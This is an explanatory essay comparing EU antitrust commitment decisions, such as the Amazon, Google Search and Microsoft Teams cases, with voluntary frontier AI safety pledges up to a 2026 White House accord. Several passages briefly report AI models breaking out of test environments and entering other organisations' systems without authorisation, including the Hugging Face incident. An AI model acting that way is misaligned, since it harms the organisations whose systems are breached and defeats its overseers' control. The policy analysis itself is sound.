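# What Antitrust Commitment Decisions Teach About Relying on Voluntary AI Safety Pledges

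## Commitment decisions and AI safety pledges

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids companies from fixing prices together, dividing a market between them or using a dominant position to shut out rivals. An authority that suspects a violation can spend years proving it, or it can end the case early if the company offers to change its conduct. The authority then makes the offer legally binding and closes the case without finding that anyone broke the law. The European Union calls this a commitment decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive and its main competition authority, adopted the first one in January 2005, over the joint sale of broadcasting rights to German Bundesliga football, and has since used the procedure in markets from electricity to online retail.

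Since 2023, frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft and hold back any model they cannot make safe. Such a promise is a pledge as long as no authority has made it legally binding. Six companies and President Donald Trump signed the most prominent American pledge of 2026, dated 29 September (the 2026 accord).

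In both antitrust commitments and voluntary AI safety pledges, a company offers terms it finds acceptable and a government accepts them. The two differ in what the government could do to the company before the company made the offer, and in what it can do if the company breaks its promise.

### How the European Commission makes a promise binding

Commitment decisions are governed by Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004 and sets out how the European Commission enforces EU competition rules. The Amazon case, which the Commission closed in December 2022, went through every stage of this process.

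A case starts with a complaint, a tip from a national authority or the Commission's own suspicion. From then on the company no longer controls what the Commission learns, because officials can demand documents and data, inspect offices without warning, and fine the company up to 1% of its total annual sales for incorrect or misleading answers. In July 2019 the Commission opened proceedings against Amazon because it suspected the company of using confidential data about independent sellers on its marketplace to help its own retail business compete with them.

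The Commission then issues a preliminary assessment, which sets out the main facts and the concerns that would justify an order to stop. If the Commission has already sent a statement of objections, the fuller set of charges that comes before a finding of violation, that document serves as the assessment. Amazon received one about seller data in November 2020. On the same day, the Commission opened a second investigation into how Amazon picked the offer it features on a product page (the "Buy Box") and which sellers it admitted to its Prime programme. The Commission later judges any commitments a company offers by whether they meet the concerns in this document.

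Under Article 9, only the company can offer commitments. The Commission cannot write and impose its own, though in practice officials say in meetings what would satisfy them. A company may offer behavioural remedies, which are rules for its conduct over time, or structural remedies, which are one-time changes to its assets or ownership, such as the sale of a business. Amazon's offer was behavioural. The company committed to keep sellers' non-public data out of its retail decisions, treat all sellers equally when ranking offers for the Buy Box, and show shoppers a second offer when it differed enough from the first in price or delivery.

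Before accepting an offer, the Commission must publish a summary of the case and the offer's main content, and give outsiders at least a month to comment, a step known as the market test. Amazon's ran from 14 July to 9 September 2022. The company improved its offer afterwards, including by extending part of it from five years to seven.

The Commission adopted its decision on 20 December 2022. In such a decision, the Commission makes the commitments binding and concludes that there are no longer grounds for action, without deciding whether the company broke the law. This gives the company only limited protection, because national courts and authorities may still examine the same conduct. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2017 in *Gasorba v Repsol*, a dispute between the tenants of a Spanish petrol station and their supplier.

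The Commission also monitors whether the company complies. It may require the company to submit periodic written reports or, as it required of Amazon, to appoint a monitoring trustee. The trustee is an independent person or firm, usually paid by the company, that checks compliance and reports to the Commission.

If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. For Amazon, which had sales of about $514 billion in 2022, the maximum fine would be roughly $51 billion. The Commission can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day until the company complies. To impose the fine, it has to prove only that the company broke its commitment, not that the original conduct was unlawful. The Commission used this power against Microsoft in 2013.

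The Commission may also reopen a case after a commitment decision, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts behind the decision have materially changed, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The same article that lets a company avoid a finding of violation gives the Commission this power.

### The alternative: a prohibition decision

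Under Article 7 of the same regulation, the Commission can instead adopt a prohibition decision, which finds a violation and orders the company to end it. This takes much more work, because the Commission has to send a statement of objections, open its file to the company and hear the defence, and its findings have to survive any appeal to the EU courts. But unlike under Article 9, it can impose remedies the company never offered, provided they are proportionate and necessary to end the violation, and it can fine the company for past conduct, again up to 10% of turnover. It can impose a structural remedy only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more.

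Antitrust cases can take more than a decade. The Commission opened proceedings over Google's comparison-shopping service in November 2010. In June 2017 it found that Google had abused its dominance in search and fined it €2.42 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024.

A company that offers commitments avoids both a fine for past conduct and a finding that it broke the law. The finding can cost more than the fine. Customers and rivals who sue for damages need not prove the violation again, because national courts may not contradict a Commission decision that establishes one. The Commission gets a change in the market sooner but gives up the punishment and the precedent. The preamble to the regulation rules out commitments where the Commission intends to impose a fine, which in practice keeps secret cartels out of the procedure.

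Article 9 applies only where the Commission already intends to order a violation to stop. A company therefore weighs any commitments it offers against the prospect of a prohibition decision. The offer is voluntary in the sense that nobody can compel it, but the company cannot simply decline and carry on as before.

### Consent decrees and UK commitments

The American counterpart is the consent decree, a settlement between the government and a company that a federal judge enters as a court order. The Department of Justice files the proposed decree with a statement of its likely effect on competition, the public has 60 days to comment, and the judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. As in the EU, the company usually admits nothing. A company that breaks the decree is in contempt of court. A decree can even break up a company, as one did in 1982 to AT&T, then the national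 telephone monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust agency, settles cases through its own consent orders, and breaches carry civil penalties.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority can accept binding commitments from companies under the Competition Act 1998. It too must consult outsiders first, for at least eleven working days, and closes the investigation without deciding whether the company broke the law. It can ask a court to enforce a broken commitment, and since January 2025 it has also been able to fine the company up to 5% of worldwide turnover.

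The three systems differ in who approves the company's promise (a commission, a judge or an agency) and in how a breach leads to a financial penalty. In all three, the authority had a legal case it could pursue without the company's consent.

### AI pledges from 2023 to the summer of 2026

The first round of AI pledges did not arise from such a case. On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September. The groundwork was political. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the president and vice president had called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 to stress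 their responsibility.

The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The promises covered models more powerful than those then on the market. The companies intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so their end date depended on Congress.

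The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies signed at first, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Under these more structured pledges, each company was to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, along with the steps it would take as a model approached them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

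Some AI companies had already published the kind of document that the Seoul summit called for, a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs around the time of the Paris meeting. Of all the AI pledges, these frameworks are the most like the text of a behavioural remedy, because they tie stated actions to stated conditions. But a company can rewrite its own framework, and several have. Outside researchers have since scored companies on these promises, and the EU AI Act now imposes legal duties on some of the same subjects.

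Government testing of models developed alongside the frameworks and was also set up by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with the US government in 2024. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Department of Commerce, added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before their public release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

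By August the White House was working on a broader framework, again voluntary, for vetting frontier models before release. It reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but had no plans to publish the framework. Only companies that might choose to take part would know the details, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). There may be good security reasons for hiding a test's details from people who want to defeat it. Still, a market test lets outsiders point out what an offer fails to cover, and here they could not see what the companies were agreeing to.

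### The 2026 accord

A public accord followed in September. President Trump posted it on Truth Social, his social network, as a page of text and a page of signatures. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83*, called it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred term for AI.

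*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges, attended the event but did not sign.

The idea for the accord came from Zuckerberg, one of its signatories. He began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He pitched the plan at that dinner, held for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to reports collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). A company writing the first draft is not a problem in itself, since Amazon also wrote its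 own commitments. But Amazon was responding to a document that set out the Commission's concerns, and rivals and customers then had eight weeks to criticize its response. The accord went from idea to signature in less time than the shortest market test EU law allows.

Its substance is four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino set out in order:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
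- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

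The pattern resembles the way listed companies control their accounts, with internal checks, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the law requires the audit of accounts, and auditors follow settled standards on what to look for. The accord's signatories still have to work out their standards, and they agreed to meet regularly to do so.

The clause about hacking was a response to real incidents rather than to a legal charge that the companies could settle by signing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

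Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", likened it to a constitution, and said he had signed it "as president" (Political Wire, *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal*, 2026). His signature did not make it a statute or a regulation, and Mascellino noted that it created no new regulatory requirements. On the same day, Trump also signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Unlike the accord, that order is legally binding on the agencies it addresses.

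The White House also named no one to enforce the accord. Duball found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements, and reported that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business promises. The accord does mention that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu read that line as keeping a tougher federal regime possible. But Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, so the companies had little reason to fear one soon.

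Supporters and critics disagreed mainly about whether the accord was enough. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step and a path toward a self-regulation standard, with other questions of frontier AI governance still open. Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

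### The task force and the December deadlines

The administration set up a task force to follow up on the accord, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This language is firmer than the accord's, but the warning states no penalty, so companies have to guess what would happen if they failed to take responsibility.

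Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine and expel members, but it works under federal securities law and the supervision of a federal regulator. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI.

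The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX replacing xAI, and that evening the White House published the results in a statement on X. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the statement at length. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce how it will implement its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the accord.

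These dates are an improvement because they make it possible to say that a company is late, which nobody could have done in October. By January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. The milestones still concern arrangements more than results. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring any auditor, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that nothing fixes when the auditor must finish the work. The board review is a weaker commitment still, because a company that tried and failed to convene the committee would have kept its word. The dates also did not change the accord's legal status. Semafor's report of the meeting, excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called it "nonbinding".

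Another pledge appeared in Britain the same week. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Talks had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. Microsoft signed these principles after not signing the American accord. No authority could have held that against it, since companies choose which pledges to sign.

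### The two instruments side by side

The Commission once relied on promises that were more like the accord than like Article 9 commitments. Before 2004 it had no general power to make commitments binding in antitrust cases, so it settled some cases informally. In August 1984 IBM promised to tell competitors about the interfaces of its System/370 mainframes early enough for them to attach their own products, and the Commission suspended its case. If IBM had broken its promise, the Commission could not have fined it for that alone, but it could have resumed the case. The accord lacks even this backing, because there is no suspended case against a particular company that could be resumed if it broke its promise.

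The accord is weaker than a commitment decision in almost every row of the comparison, but it has some advantages. A commitment decision binds only the companies under investigation, and the authority first needs a plausible theory that they broke competition law. Six companies, most of them direct competitors, joined the accord in one afternoon, and nobody had to show that a poorly controlled model breaks any law. For a risk that no statute yet describes, a voluntary pledge may be the only kind of promise a government can get quickly.

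| | EU commitment decision | The 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds the company by a decision of the Commission | None; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Trigger | An investigation, then a preliminary assessment that names the Commission's concerns | A run of AI security incidents, without a legal case for the signatories to settle |
| Consultation | A market test of at least one month | No public consultation announced; reports say Zuckerberg drafted the text |
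| Monitor | The Commission, through company reports and often a monitoring trustee | An internal team, an external auditor that the company hires and a board committee; a government task force meets the companies |
| Sanction | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay | None announced |
| Duration | Usually a fixed term; five years for some of Amazon's commitments and seven for others | No term announced; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
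| Rules for change | The Commission may reopen the case after a material change of facts, a breach or misleading information | No procedure announced; the text allows that laws or regulations may follow |

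## Negotiating under threat and testing the offer on outsiders

A company under investigation can offer commitments, or it can fight the case and risk a prohibition decision. Commitments reduce the profit the company makes from the practice under investigation, so it will offer them only if it expects to lose more by fighting.

Polo and Rey (2022), in *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments*, turned this comparison into a model. The company knows whether its practice harms competition, while the authority can only guess. An investigation costs both sides money. If the practice is harmful, there is some chance that the authority finds proof, bans the practice and fines the company. A company with a harmful practice will therefore offer commitments as long as:

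*cost of the commitments ≤ its own cost of the investigation + chance of proof × (profit lost to a ban + fine)*

### A worked example

Suppose a software company expects to earn €1 billion from a practice that shuts out rivals (the numbers here are invented). Defending itself would cost €20 million, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the case against it will be proved. If that happens, it would lose the €1 billion and probably be fined €600 million. Its expected loss from fighting is therefore €20 million plus half of €1.6 billion, or €820 million, which is the most it would give up in a settlement.

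The authority will accept only commitments that are worth at least as much to it as an investigation. Suppose it is sure that the practice is harmful but still has to prove it, that the practice does the public €2 billion of harm, and that a full investigation would cost the two sides €100 million together. An investigation with a 50% chance of success removes €1 billion of harm on average, which is worth €900 million after costs. Commitments that remove 45% of the harm are worth the same. Polo and Rey assume that a commitment reduces harm and profit by the same proportion, so these commitments would cost the company 45% of its profit from the practice, or €450 million.

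Under the EU rules, the company makes the offer. If it can guess that the lowest offer the regulator would accept is €450 million, it has no reason to offer more, even though it would have paid up to €820 million.

| Chance of proof | Fine | Most the company would give up | Least the authority would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €600 million | €820 million | €450 million |
| 50% | None | €520 million | €450 million |
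| 10% | €600 million | €180 million | €50 million |
| 5% | €600 million | €100 million | Nothing |

If proof is less likely, both the floor and the ceiling fall. A smaller fine lowers only the ceiling, because the authority in the model cares about removing harm and gains nothing from the fine itself. The fine therefore matters most when the authority bargains hard enough to push the company above the floor.

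In the last row, an investigation has a 5% chance of success, so it removes €100 million of harm on average and costs €100 million. The authority gains nothing by investigating, and a company that knows this has no reason to offer anything, however large a fine the law allows.

In real cases, a company is willing to concede more to avoid damages claims or a precedent that would bind its other products. Remedies also rarely reduce profit and harm in proportion. Companies look for commitments that cost them little and seem to fix a lot, and an authority that knows less about the business may not notice when they fix less than they appear to.

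### Whether easy settlements weaken deterrence

The option to settle also affects what companies do before any investigation begins. In the model, an authority that cannot accept commitments investigates every practice that is very likely to be harmful, so the software company would expect to lose €820 million by adopting its practice. Once commitments are available, it can settle for €450 million. The authority also investigates less often. In the outcome Polo and Rey derive for practices of this kind, it investigates companies that offer no commitments just often enough to make those with harmful practices indifferent between settling and risking an investigation, which is about 55% of the time in this example. The expected cost of a harmful practice falls by almost half, so more companies will try one.

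For practices that are less likely to be harmful, the effect is less clear, because the authority would rarely have investigated them anyway and a modest commitment may be better than no action. In their October 2024 revision, Polo and Rey concluded that in most cases the EU procedure does not improve enforcement. They also found that, whenever enforcement is worthwhile, letting the authority propose the commitments works better than both the current procedure and a system without commitments.

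Supporters of settlements often point to the money they save. *How should antitrust laws be enforced?* (2022), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, explains that an authority eager to save the cost of an investigation will accept less. In the interview's example, an authority that had to ignore this saving would hold out for €500 million instead of €450 million.

The main argument for settling is speed. *Microsoft fined for non-compliance*, a blog post from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, points out that an antitrust case can outlast the computer or tablet it concerns. A fine years later is little comfort to people who overpaid for a product they no longer use. An early settlement also stops the company from profiting while the case drags on, which reduces the reward for breaking the law.

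In an earlier model of the same two effects, *On the optimal use of commitment decisions under European competition law*, Choné, Souam and Vialfont found that the best policy trades deterrence against the early return of competition, and that an authority generally cannot stick to that policy unless it can credibly announce it before companies choose their conduct. An authority would like companies to believe that it will refuse to settle serious cases. But once it has a serious case and customers are losing money every month, a quick settlement looks attractive, and companies can expect this.

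Settlements also leave the law unclear. Gautier and Petit (2015), in *Optimal Enforcement of Competition Policy*, distinguished uncertainty about the facts of a case from uncertainty about the law, and found commitments a poor choice when the law is very uncertain. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano (2020), in *Litigation and the Informational Value of Precedent*, found that when penalties are high enough, authorities undervalue the precedents that litigation would produce. A precedent would help most in cases about novel practices, which are also the cases an authority is least sure of winning.

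The European Commission settled many cases in the commitment procedure's first decade. Polo and Rey cite a count of 47 decisions on abuse of dominance between 2004 and 2013, of which 27 were commitment decisions. In *Has the Commission kicked its addiction to commitments decisions?*, the competition lawyer Costesec (2016) reports that, by some statistics, commitments ended more than 90% of all non-cartel cases between 2008 and early 2013. By the time she wrote, the Commission seemed less inclined to use them.

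The best-known statement of the worry about overuse is Wils's *Ten Years of Commitment Decisions Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003*, which notes that more than half of the Commission's formal non-cartel decisions over the decade were commitment decisions. With a share that high, companies could reasonably expect a chance to settle, and in the models that expectation weakens deterrence. The high share does not prove overuse, though, since the Commission may have had many cases that suited the procedure.

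### The Alrosa ruling

A company that settles under pressure might also give up too much. The Court of Justice addressed this possibility in *Commission v Alrosa* in June 2010.

Alrosa, a Russian diamond producer, had agreed to sell rough diamonds worth $800 million a year to De Beers, the world's largest producer. The Commission objected that the deal would take an important rival supplier off the market. The two companies first offered to reduce the sales in stages to $275 million a year. The Commission published that offer, received mostly negative comments and asked for more. De Beers alone then offered to stop all purchases from Alrosa starting in 2009. The Commission made this offer binding in February 2006, and Alrosa, which stood to lose its biggest customer, challenged the decision in court.

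The EU's lower court annulled the decision in 2007, holding that a complete ban went further than necessary, but the Court of Justice reversed that judgment. The Commission has to show that nothing milder would work when it imposes a remedy in a prohibition decision. If a company volunteers commitments instead, the Commission only has to check that they meet its concerns and that the company has not offered something less burdensome that would meet them equally well. It need not look for milder solutions itself, and the courts intervene only if its assessment is plainly wrong. A company that offers commitments therefore accepts that they may go beyond what the Commission could have ordered.

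The ruling gives the Commission great freedom in negotiation, and few companies are likely to challenge a decision in court, since they have little reason to contest their own offers. Bruegel's *Commitments or prohibition?* (2014) observed that commitment decisions seldom reach a court. Outsiders have more reason to sue, and in 2020 the Court gave them some protection. It annulled a decision that made commitments by the film studio Paramount binding, because the Commission had not properly considered the contractual rights of the French broadcaster Canal+.

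*Alrosa* points to the opposite problem from the deterrence models. An authority with a strong case can get more by agreement than it could lawfully order, while one with a weak case gets less than the public needs. Either way, the outcome depends on the authority's threat, and a judge is unlikely to correct it.

### The market test

Because the courts review these decisions so little, much depends on the people who comment beforehand. Article 27(4) of Regulation 1/2003 opens the market test to "interested third parties", mostly the company's rivals, suppliers and customers, along with trade associations and consumer groups.

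Rivals and customers know things that the Commission does not. A rival can estimate from its own sales whether a new screen design or a price change would bring back any customers, and a customer can tell whether it would use the new option. Their comments do not bind the Commission. It passes the substance of them to the company, which may then improve its offer. If the changes alter the nature or scope of the commitments, the Commission runs a new test.

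Commenters need to know what the offer is supposed to fix, but the published summary of the case is short. Bruegel (2014) therefore recommended that the Commission publish its objections in full.

### Google's three offers

The Commission's investigation of Google Search is the best-known case in which outsiders' objections helped prevent a settlement. When users searched for a product, Google placed results from its own price-comparison service near the top of the page, with pictures, while its ranking algorithms ranked rival comparison sites much lower. Foundem, a small British comparison site, was among the first to complain.

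In May 2012 Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, publicly named four concerns and invited Google to address them. They were Google's treatment of rival search services, its use of other sites' content, its exclusive advertising deals with websites, and its limits on moving advertising campaigns to competing platforms. The following January the US Federal Trade Commission ended its own investigation of Google with partly non-binding promises. In a blog post two months later, Bruegel noted the harsh criticism of those promises and expected the European case to end in a settlement as well.

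Google made its first formal offer in April 2013. For five years, it would label links to its own specialised services, set them apart from ordinary results and show links to three rival services nearby. The Commission published the offer and took comments until late June. Complainants objected that the labels might draw even more attention to Google's results, which would keep their pictures and their place on the page, and that rivals would get plain links that few people would click. In July, Almunia told Google that the offer was not enough.

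The second offer, in October, made the links to rivals larger and more visible. The Commission sent questions to the complainants and to those who had commented before, instead of publishing the text. Their replies were again largely negative, and in December Almunia rejected this version too.

In February 2014 Google went further and offered to show three rivals in a comparable format whenever it promoted one of its own specialised services, with pictures where its own results had them. Almunia said this could settle the case and he saw no need for another market test. He planned to write to the complainants explaining why he intended to reject their complaints, and then to make the commitments binding.

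The complainants objected to the deal in their replies to those letters. In product searches, rivals would have to bid against one another for the three places and pay Google for each click, and the complainants argued that this auction would hand Google much of their profit. Publishers and several French and German politicians also attacked the deal. In September 2014 Almunia said that some of the replies contained new arguments and data, and asked Google to improve its offer once more. He left office that autumn without a settlement.

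His successor, Margrethe Vestager, sent Google a statement of objections in April 2015, limited to comparison shopping. The Commission issued its prohibition decision in June 2017, fining Google €2.42 billion and ordering it to treat rival comparison services and its own equally within 90 days. By then the Commission had analysed about 1.7 billion search queries and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results.

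The complainants had a stake in the outcome. Some competed directly with Google, Microsoft backed some of the groups that campaigned against the deal, and a rival may prefer a fine for Google to any remedy Google would accept. The collapse also delayed a remedy, since the 2014 commitments would have taken effect about three years before the order did. Still, the three offers grew steadily more generous. Each improvement came after the Commission had refused the previous version or made clear that it would, which it could do because it had another way to end the case.

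The fine was about 3% of the 2016 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, well under the 10% maximum. If Google expected a fine of that size, years of additional profit from the practice may have been worth more to it than a quick settlement.

### Microsoft Teams

In the Microsoft Teams case, comments improved the offer without causing it to fail. Slack, the maker of a workplace messaging program, complained in July 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams, its own chat and video-call program, to Office. Microsoft began selling some Office suites without Teams in Europe in 2023, but the Commission considered this insufficient and sent a statement of objections in June 2024.

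Microsoft then offered to sell suites without Teams at a lower price, to let existing customers switch to them, and to make it easier for competing programs to work with its software. It would also let customers take their Teams data elsewhere. The Commission opened the market test in May 2025.

After the comments came in, Microsoft increased the price difference between some suites with and without Teams by 50%. It also agreed to show the versions without Teams alongside the others when advertising the suites on its website. The price difference matters to rivals because customers who save little by dropping Teams have less money to spend on a competing product and little reason to switch. The Commission made the improved commitments binding in September 2025. Most of them last seven years, and those on data and compatibility last ten.

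### What stood behind the 2026 accord

For the six signatories of the 2026 accord, the official part of the inequality was close to zero. Signing closed no case, so it did not spare them a ban, a fine or the cost of an investigation. A new law was not a pressing threat either. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress was at an impasse, and Duball reported that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told reporters technical progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier set of House proposals.

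A company facing such a weak threat can be expected to offer only what costs it little. The accord fits that expectation. Auditors and board committees are cheap compared with delaying a profitable model, and none of the four layers of control specifies when a company must delay one. But the accord could be weak for other reasons, such as how quickly the parties wrote it. And the Seoul promise to stop developing a model that is too risky could be very expensive to keep, although no sanction enforced it. The companies limited their exposure under that promise by setting the risk thresholds themselves.

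Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that pressure also comes from outside government. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", and a company that loses its customers' trust can lose more than any regulator would take. A company should therefore add the sales, staff and investment it would lose after a scandal to the right-hand side of the inequality, along with the chance that a scandal would push Congress to act.

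There are signs of such pressure. On the day of the accord, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. OpenAI also faces a class action over an incident in which its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs invoke a California computer-fraud law and argue that the company cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own. Anthropic warned potential investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such lawsuits are the closest equivalent to the fine in the inequality, although they concern harm already done, not whether a company kept to the accord.

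Reputation works less well where outsiders cannot see what happened. On the same day, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. During those months, the decision did not hurt OpenAI's public reputation because people did not know about it. The news did not obviously frighten investors either. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

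Customers also have less incentive to act on risks to other people. A business that buys an AI model will notice if it writes bad code, and can change supplier. The risk that the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital gives the business much less reason to leave.

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns that voluntary rules were meant to be temporary, and that treating them as permanent could produce a decade of promises without accountability. The antitrust cases partly support Londono's more hopeful view of self-regulation, since companies do make useful offers without being ordered to. But Google and Microsoft improved their offers while an authority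 that could prohibit their conduct was waiting for an answer.

### Who could test an AI safety offer

An AI safety pledge has no obvious counterpart to Foundem or Slack, which, as rivals, stood to lose money if the antitrust remedy was weak. Other AI developers have the technical knowledge to criticise a pledge, but the main ones signed the same text, and a loose standard suits all of them because it may save them the cost of meeting a stricter one.

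The closest match is an organisation that a model has already harmed. Hugging Face could use its own records to judge whether a proposed control would have stopped the break-in. Hospitals, banks and power companies could judge whether a control would stop the attacks they fear, and insurers have a financial interest in estimating the damage correctly. For biological risks there may be no earlier victim to ask, so specialists in public health and biosecurity would have to comment instead. Independent model evaluators and the developers' own staff know more about the technology, but evaluators often depend on the developers for access, and staff depend on them for their jobs.

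All of them would know less than the commenters in an antitrust case. The owner of a comparison site could see its visitor numbers fall, but nobody outside an AI company can see how an unreleased model behaves or which tests the company skipped. Some details also have to stay secret because an attacker could use them. A government could publish the main terms for everyone and show the sensitive parts to a small group of cleared reviewers. It would also have to state its concerns first, as the Commission does in its preliminary assessment, so that commenters don't each judge the offer against a different danger.

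None of this needs a new statute if the companies agree, and the accord's deadlines leave room for it. Companies have to announce their plans for technical controls at the end of December. A company that also published its draft standards then would leave a month for comments before the standards are due, the same length as the shortest EU market test.

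## Whether antitrust remedies were carried out and whether they worked

A commitment that passes a market test can still fail, because the company may not do what it promised or may do so with little effect. People who study remedies therefore distinguish implementation (whether the company did what the remedy required) from effectiveness (whether the remedy achieved the authority's aim).

Microsoft carried out a remedy that the Commission ordered in March 2004, but the remedy did not help its rivals. The Commission had found that Microsoft abused its dominance by building its media player into Windows, which put the player on nearly every new PC and left rival players at a disadvantage. It ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without the player. Microsoft did so, but at the same price as the full version, which the order allowed. Hardly anyone bought it, since few customers will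 pay as much for a product that does less. In the Teams case two decades later, Microsoft had to charge less for the version sold without Teams.

### The 2025 study for the European Commission

The broadest evidence on such failures in Europe comes from *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues, 2025), a study that the Commission paid for and published in February 2025. It collected every non-cartel antitrust decision the Commission took between January 2003 and December 2022, and examined twelve cases in depth. The team included the law firm Grimaldi Alliance, the economic consultancy NERA, a law professor from the University of Leeds and Thomas Hoehn, an experienced monitoring trustee. The Commission had reviewed its merger remedies in 2005, but nobody had examined its antitrust remedies in the same way before this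 study.

The team counted 57 prohibition decisions and 51 commitment decisions. About four-fifths of the prohibition decisions only ordered the company to stop its conduct, and the other 12 also imposed remedies. Every commitment decision contains a remedy offered by the company, so companies had proposed the remedies in 51 of the 63 decisions that contained any.

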